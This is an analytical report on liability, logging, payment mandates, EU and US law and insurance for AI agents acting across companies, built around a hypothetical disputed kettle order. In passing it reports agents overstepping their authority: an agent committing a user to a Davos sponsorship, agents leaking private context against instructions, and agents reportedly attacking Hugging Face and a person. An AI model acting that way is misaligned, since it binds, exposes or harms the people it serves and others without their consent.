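In the kettle case, every token could have been valid. The buyer worked for the retailer, the agent was registered, and the retailer had allowed it to create orders. The chain would prove that the agent had authority to use the marketplace, but it would be weak evidence about fault. It would not show whether the retailer should have trained the buyer better, whether the supplier should have asked about payment, or what either company meant by "authorised".

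More precise permissions would narrow the gap. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that allows much finer limits than a general permission such as "create_order". The retailer could have permitted reservations but not commitments to pay, and the marketplace could have blocked the order. But the marketplace would first have to define both kinds of order and make its software treat them differently, so the organisations would still need a shared vocabulary. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is intended to carry the details of a permission along a chain and reduce the authority at each delegation.

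In the comments below NIST's article, one reader points out that every identity and permission can be valid while the work drifts away from what the user originally wanted. A commenter from the security company Hushmesh adds that anyone who relies on another organisation's agent also relies on that organisation's administrators, key management and policy systems. Hushmesh sells an alternative, but its point applies to the kettle case, where the supplier would be trusting an identity server it had never seen.

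### What agent protocols record

Tokens cover only permission, so the terms of a deal have to come from other records. Two protocols handle much of the agent traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Booth and colleagues note that it relies on OAuth to authorise access. An MCP request contains the tool's name and the details the agent supplied, and the reply contains the result. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents with each other. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it, and the two then exchange messages about a numbered task.

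These messages would make good evidence if someone kept them. A retailer could show which order form its agent filled in, and a supplier could show what it received. But a protocol for sending messages doesn't necessarily require anyone to store them. MCP lets a tool send log messages to the agent's software, but it leaves their content largely to the developer and sets no common period for keeping them. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their internal workings. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the messages don't show why the supplier treated "yes" as approval for payment.

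Critics have some reason to complain that tracing and logging are not standardised. Hsu and colleagues observe that agent governance and security tools each use their own data formats. Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent so that others can verify the records and nobody can secretly alter them, which suggests that NIST did not consider the matter settled.

MCP's developers have since addressed part of the complaint with a convention called SEP-414. It specifies where to put a standard trace identifier in a message, so that different systems can link their records of the same task. This should save investigators a lot of work matching timestamps, but the convention does not require anyone to keep the records, disclose them or explain what a field meant.

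Tools are also getting harder to vet. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI-written code may be good, but a company that traces a fault to one of these tools may find that no human knows the code well.

### Signed payment mandates

Payments are the best working example of shared evidence, because several companies need to agree that a purchase was genuine before money moves. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. Holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards can use it to authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the transaction. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems at around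 the same time.

A signed mandate adds evidence of what the customer approved. Google proposed a set of mandates in its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with support from more than 60 organisations. If the customer is present, the merchant prepares a cart with exact items and prices, and the customer signs it. If the agent will shop alone, the customer signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. Another mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved.

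For the kettle order, the supplier could have refused to book a lorry until it received a signed mandate for $36,000. The retailer's agent would have had none to send, because nobody had approved the payment. The supplier would then have learned from the missing signature that the payment was unapproved, which it could not tell from the word "authorised".

This protection depends on who holds the signing key. If the retailer let the agent sign mandates itself, or gave it a broad intent mandate for winter stock, the order could have gone through with a valid mandate. The same could happen if a buyer signed without reading. The mandate would still be useful afterwards, because both companies would have the same proof of what the buyer had approved, so any dispute would be narrower.

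Unlike most dealings between agents, card payments also run through networks that already have members, binding rules and a procedure for disputes, so the networks are equipped to handle a mandate. The launches show that banks and merchants can identify agents' purchases in live use, but not how many people use the systems or how often the records have settled a dispute. Many business orders are paid by invoice, with no card network that could require a mandate.

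### Privacy, secrecy and control of the registry

Better records expose more about people. A log that ties every agent to a named buyer also shows when that person works, what they look for and how fast they approve things. Agents make this worse by oversharing. Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents routinely revealed private context despite instructions to withhold it, for example by disclosing when another person was free. To limit this exposure, an agent can work with placeholders instead of customers' names, and cryptography can let a company prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

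Companies also have secrets to protect. The kettle supplier's log would reveal its customers, its spare stock and perhaps the lowest price it would accept. If competing sellers could read one another's entries, their agents might use the shared log to settle on higher prices. It would be safer for each company to keep its own records and deposit only a digital fingerprint of them with the marketplace. In a dispute, the company would open the relevant records to an investigator, who could check that they still matched the fingerprint. Hsu and colleagues use such fingerprints to link a profile to its evidence.

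Small firms may struggle to pay for signing systems, joint tests and independent assessors. Hsu and colleagues hope shared benchmarks will help banks that cannot afford to evaluate agents themselves. They also propose letting an agent inherit part of its profile from the platform it runs on, which should make a basic profile cheap. However, if the platform breaches its stated limits, every profile that depends on it becomes void, so a small bank could lose its agent's profile because of a fault it could not prevent.

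Whoever runs the identity registry would have considerable power, because a company whose agents lose their credentials may be unable to trade. Reid and colleagues cite a warning that identity systems are vulnerable to vendor lock-in. The risk is greater if the operator also sells goods on the same marketplace. Their framework does not address this conflict of interest, because it treats a platform's own agents as ordinary participants and does not examine market failures.

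A public registry might be fairer. Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes a discussion draft from US Senator Mark Warner that suggests a registry of trusted agents under the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A government registry would have no products of its own to sell, but it could be slow or open to political pressure, and it would not automatically cover sellers in other countries. Whether the registry is public or private, a company that loses its credentials should be able to get reasons and appeal to someone independent, so that the registry is accountable too.

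## Liability law and insurance when several organisations contribute to a harm

The law binds companies even if they decline to join a registry or sign a trade agreement. A court can order the retailer to pay a shop it has never dealt with, and can make companies hand over records they would rather keep private, which voluntary standards cannot do. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the new laws that cover AI leave out much of what went wrong with the kettle order.

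### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is the simplest of the new laws. If an AI system allegedly harmed the plaintiff, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law's definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025), so it includes agents.

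AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new duty to pay. The plaintiff must still win under existing law, such as the rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

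Suppose the small shop sued the retailer, the vendor and the laboratory in California. None of them could argue as a defence that the agent acted on its own. But each could blame the other two, or the kettle supplier, and the retailer could also argue that it had no reason to foresee a loss to a shop it had never heard of. Anita Srinivasan argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that AB 316 assumes one AI system with an identifiable developer, and gives courts little help when three companies' systems interact.

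### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides most duties between an AI system's provider, which develops it and puts its name on it, and its deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk confirms that the rules for AI systems also apply to agents. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products, so they would almost certainly not cover an agent that buys kettles.

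Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent must ensure that the agent meets the Act's technical requirements (Future of Life Institute, *Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and other parties*). The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*).

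Under the Act's article on supply chains, reproduced with its 2026 amendments in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the retailer started using a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, it would take on all the provider's duties. The vendor would then have to give the retailer technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But the vendor does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale might be enough to meet this condition, and the retailer would then have to comply without the vendor's help.

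Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the companies that supply its models, tools and services. The agreements must specify what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The requirement resembles ISO/IEC 42001's control on allocating responsibilities, but authorities can fine companies that ignore the Article 25 requirement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added those fines.

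Written agreements are hard to arrange when an agent chooses its tools as it works. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of an agent that calls a search engine. The search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether the Act exempts it, since a free service is not necessarily open-source. (Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.) *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. It recommends that providers begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. A provider could make a complete list only by restricting what the agent may connect to.

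Companies have more time to prepare than they expected because the Digital Omnibus regulation postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: transparency for agents that deal with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products first marketed or used after 8 December 2026 |
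| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company with an older agent may therefore have a reason to avoid major design changes.

The EU's transparency rules already apply and could help identify who is behind an anonymous agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that, under the EU's guidelines, an agent capable of dealing with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had followed such a rule, he would have known whom to ask for an explanation. The rule would not apply to two agents negotiating with each other, because it only covers dealings with people.

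The AI Act punishes breaches with fines, which do not compensate anyone. The fines that the EU's AI Office imposes go into the EU budget.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for damage caused by defective products and replaces a product liability law from 1985. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive expressly counts software as a product. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

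Suppose a family buys a home-management agent that runs on a laboratory's model and deals with a heating company's agent. It misreads a message in January and turns off the boiler, and a burst pipe floods the living room. The family could claim from the agent's vendor as the manufacturer and, if the model was a defective component, from the laboratory too. Several features of the directive would help them:

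- **Joint liability.** If both firms are liable, the family can recover the whole amount from either, and the firms can argue afterwards about their shares.
- **Interaction with other products.** In deciding whether the agent was defective, the court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The vendor cannot reduce its payment because the heating company also made a mistake.
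- **Disclosure.** Once the family has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to produce relevant evidence. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut this.
- **Time.** The family has three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

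Contracts cannot take these rights away from an injured person. These rights come closer to closing an accountability gap than anything else in these laws, because the victim doesn't need to find the faulty step before getting access to the evidence.

But the directive would not help anyone in the kettle case. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out companies. The damage must be an injury, harm to property that is not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used professionally. Even if the small shop belonged to one person, lost kettle sales would not count. The directive also does not make ordinary deployers liable, because a company that merely uses an agent is not its manufacturer. Victims would have to claim against the deployer under other national laws.

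Another weakness of the disclosure rule is that defendants have to produce only the evidence at their disposal, so a vendor that never kept logs might truthfully say it had nothing to disclose. The family could still rely on the rule about complexity, but their position would be weaker than if the vendor had kept good records.

### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was pending before the Senate's commerce committee. In September, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that AI bills had made little progress in Congress that session.

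The bill is for consumers who want agents to shop or manage accounts for them. Large platforms would have to let in outside agents on fair terms, and the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep auditable records in real time. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) summarised the June draft as giving agents a duty of loyalty to their users. That duty would protect a user from a vendor that takes hidden commissions, but it would offer much less to a supplier or shop on the other side of the deal.

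Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses from unauthorised actions. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The kettle order raises the same questions between businesses, which the bill doesn't cover.

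Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would assign losses more directly. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers and deployers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The section headings on congress.wiki refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so the bill might cover companies that the EU directive leaves out.

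### What courts have decided

The best-known rulings on AI mistakes concern one company or professional using one system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a defence much like the one AB316 now bars in California. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court blamed lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and for defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed.

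Families who sued over harm to young people who talked to Character.AI's companion chatbots also sued Google as a technology provider. These lawsuits may clarify how a developer and its supplier share liability, but they involve only one company's chatbots, so they won't clarify what happens when two companies' agents misunderstand each other.

The closest real dispute to the kettle order ended without a ruling. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

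A court might have asked whether the agent had "apparent authority". This doctrine can bind a principal to a deal that its agent had no permission to make, if the principal gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had permission. The kettle supplier could argue that the retailer gave it such a reason by letting the agent use the retailer's marketplace account. Courts developed the doctrine for human agents. They do not appear to have ruled yet on a loss that arose between several firms' AI agents, and Srinivasan treats such cases as still to come.

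### Who should pay for the kettles

Four approaches dominate the debate over who should pay. They would lead to different results in the kettle case:

| Approach | Who would probably pay | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer | The vendor, perhaps with the laboratory | The agent or its model was defective |
| Liability for the deployer | The retailer | The retailer's agent placed the order |
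| Negligence | Any company that took too little care | What each company should have done differently |
| Allocation by interaction | Whoever was responsible for the step that left the agreed task | Where the agent departed from its instructions |

Strict liability for developers is attractive because a vendor can correct a fault in every copy of its agent, and a laboratory in every copy of its model. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in current law, especially for model developers. Christina Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after a customer starts using it, and she wants the law to give them duties that reflect this influence (summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

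In the kettle case, however, a defect is hard to identify. The agent answered yes because of how the retailer's manual defined "authorised". A court might decide that a safe agent would have asked a human before completing a binding form, in which case the vendor should pay. Making the laboratory pay would be harder to justify, because it could not see the form or either manual.

Making the retailer, as deployer, pay is much simpler for the supplier, which knows the retailer's name and has its order. The retailer also chose to use an agent and could have limited what the agent was allowed to sign. If the vendor was at fault, the retailer could try to recover the money under their contract. But a small retailer may have accepted terms that exclude most of the vendor's liability, and would then bear the loss.

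Negligence fits the facts of the case best, because several companies could have taken more care. The retailer let its agent fill in binding forms, the marketplace left a vital field undefined, and the supplier sent $36,000 of kettles without checking that anyone had approved payment. A court could divide the loss among them, but it would need records from all of them, and the legal fees could easily exceed the value of the kettles. Common-law courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to somebody who had no contract with the defendant.

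In the fourth approach, Yao proposes that courts use the log of interactions between a person and an agent. If the person controlled every step, the court would treat the agent as a tool and apply ordinary product law. If the person set the goal and the agent chose the means, the court would ask whether the harmful step was part of the task they had in effect agreed on. If the agent changed its goals without checking with the person, it would resemble an employee who left their work to do something unrelated, and the developer might be strictly liable.

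Yao's method works well for the Davos sponsorship. The log would show a request for meetings, followed by a large financial commitment that Heyneman was never offered a chance to reject. In the kettle case, the method leads to two answers, because whether the agent left its task depends on whose definition of "authorised" applies. A court would still have to choose between the two definitions, because the method covers one person's dealings with one agent.

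For business deals, the best arrangement is probably to make the deployer liable to its counterparty first and let it recover from any vendor that contributed to the loss. This gives the supplier someone to claim against and the retailer a reason to choose a vendor that keeps good records. The small shop may have an even easier route, because if a seller firmly promised it the kettles, it could claim for breach of contract without proving anything about AI. It would need the more complicated rules only if the contract allowed the seller to cancel.

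### Whether the law should require traceable agents

All four approaches require someone to reconstruct what happened, so Srinivasan argues that the law should make this possible before serious harm occurs. Victims may be able to sue several companies together, but a court cannot divide the blame unless it knows what each agent contributed. If one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which then calls a third company's, the victim may have no record of what passed between them. The first company may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

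Srinivasan would require companies to log each handoff between agents, including the instructions, the outputs and the agent's developer. Agents would need verifiable identities that link them to their developers. Legislators would have to decide how to divide liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the agent that assembled the others is mainly responsible, unless that developer can show otherwise.

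Other scholars think existing law needs fewer changes. The Regulatory Review summarises an article in which Maarten Herbosch argues that tort law needs "targeted refinements" for AI rather than an overhaul. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, and compares the difficulty of proving causation to problems courts already handle in medical malpractice cases.

In the malpractice case *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. California's highest court allowed him to call on all of them to explain what had happened, even though they did not all work for the same employer. A judge could take a similar approach to several companies whose agents took part in one transaction. But someone harmed by a chain of agents may not know which companies to sue, whereas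 the patient knew who had been in the operating theatre.

Compulsory logs and identities would therefore help most at the start of a case, when victims need to find out whose agents were involved. They would also stop companies from gaining an advantage in court by keeping no records. They would help less in the case of the kettle order, where the two companies already knew each other and the missing evidence was in their manuals. Courts had the power to order companies to produce such documents long before AI agents existed.

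Compulsory logging would add costs to millions of harmless transactions as well as the few that go wrong. It would make sense to begin with agents that can sign contracts, move money or change other companies' systems, and leave out those that only look things up.

### How insurers would price an agent

Companies buy insurance partly because a right to compensation is worth little if the liable company cannot pay. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe an insurance market that is not ready for agents. They estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning that it fell under ordinary cyber, professional or general liability policies that neither mentioned agents nor charged for them. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would gain from a larger market, but the contributors also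 include people from established insurers and universities.

With silent cover, an insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced, and a retailer may discover after an accident that its policy does not apply. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. If the retailer's policy had a broad exclusion, the retailer might have to bear the whole cost of the kettles, and a victim could be left claiming against a company with no cover.

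Insurers normally set prices from years of past claims, which they do not have for agents. They also lack standardised records of incidents and near misses, and many do not know how much their customers use agents. Even good records would soon be out of date, because agents' abilities change within months. Trout and colleagues therefore propose basing the initial price on test results, then adjusting it for the agent's safeguards, its permissions and the industry it works in.

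Suppose the retailer's agent places 5,000 orders a year, and tests suggest that one in 1,000 will go wrong, at an average cost of $8,000. The insurer would expect five bad orders a year, costing $40,000, and would charge somewhat more than that to cover its expenses. If human approval of binding orders would catch four of the five, the expected loss would fall to $8,000. That would give the retailer a financial reason to pay for the approvals, and the insurer a reason to check that someone was actually reading the orders.

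This calculation depends on tests that resemble real trade, and tests with a simulated supplier may not. Shared claims data could correct misleading test results over time. Trout and colleagues cite a project that pooled malpractice claims against anaesthetists and helped to develop safer practices and reduce premiums.

Insurers also have to consider simultaneous losses. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. If a thousand retailers each lost $40,000, it would cost their insurers $40 million at once, although each retailer might have seemed a modest risk on its own. Insurers would have to charge extra for this possibility or limit their cover.

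For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. They acknowledge that insurers cannot enforce this exclusion without logs that show where a failure began. In a dispute over the kettles, the retailer's insurer might need the laboratory's records to justify refusing the claim, and the retailer might need them to challenge the refusal.
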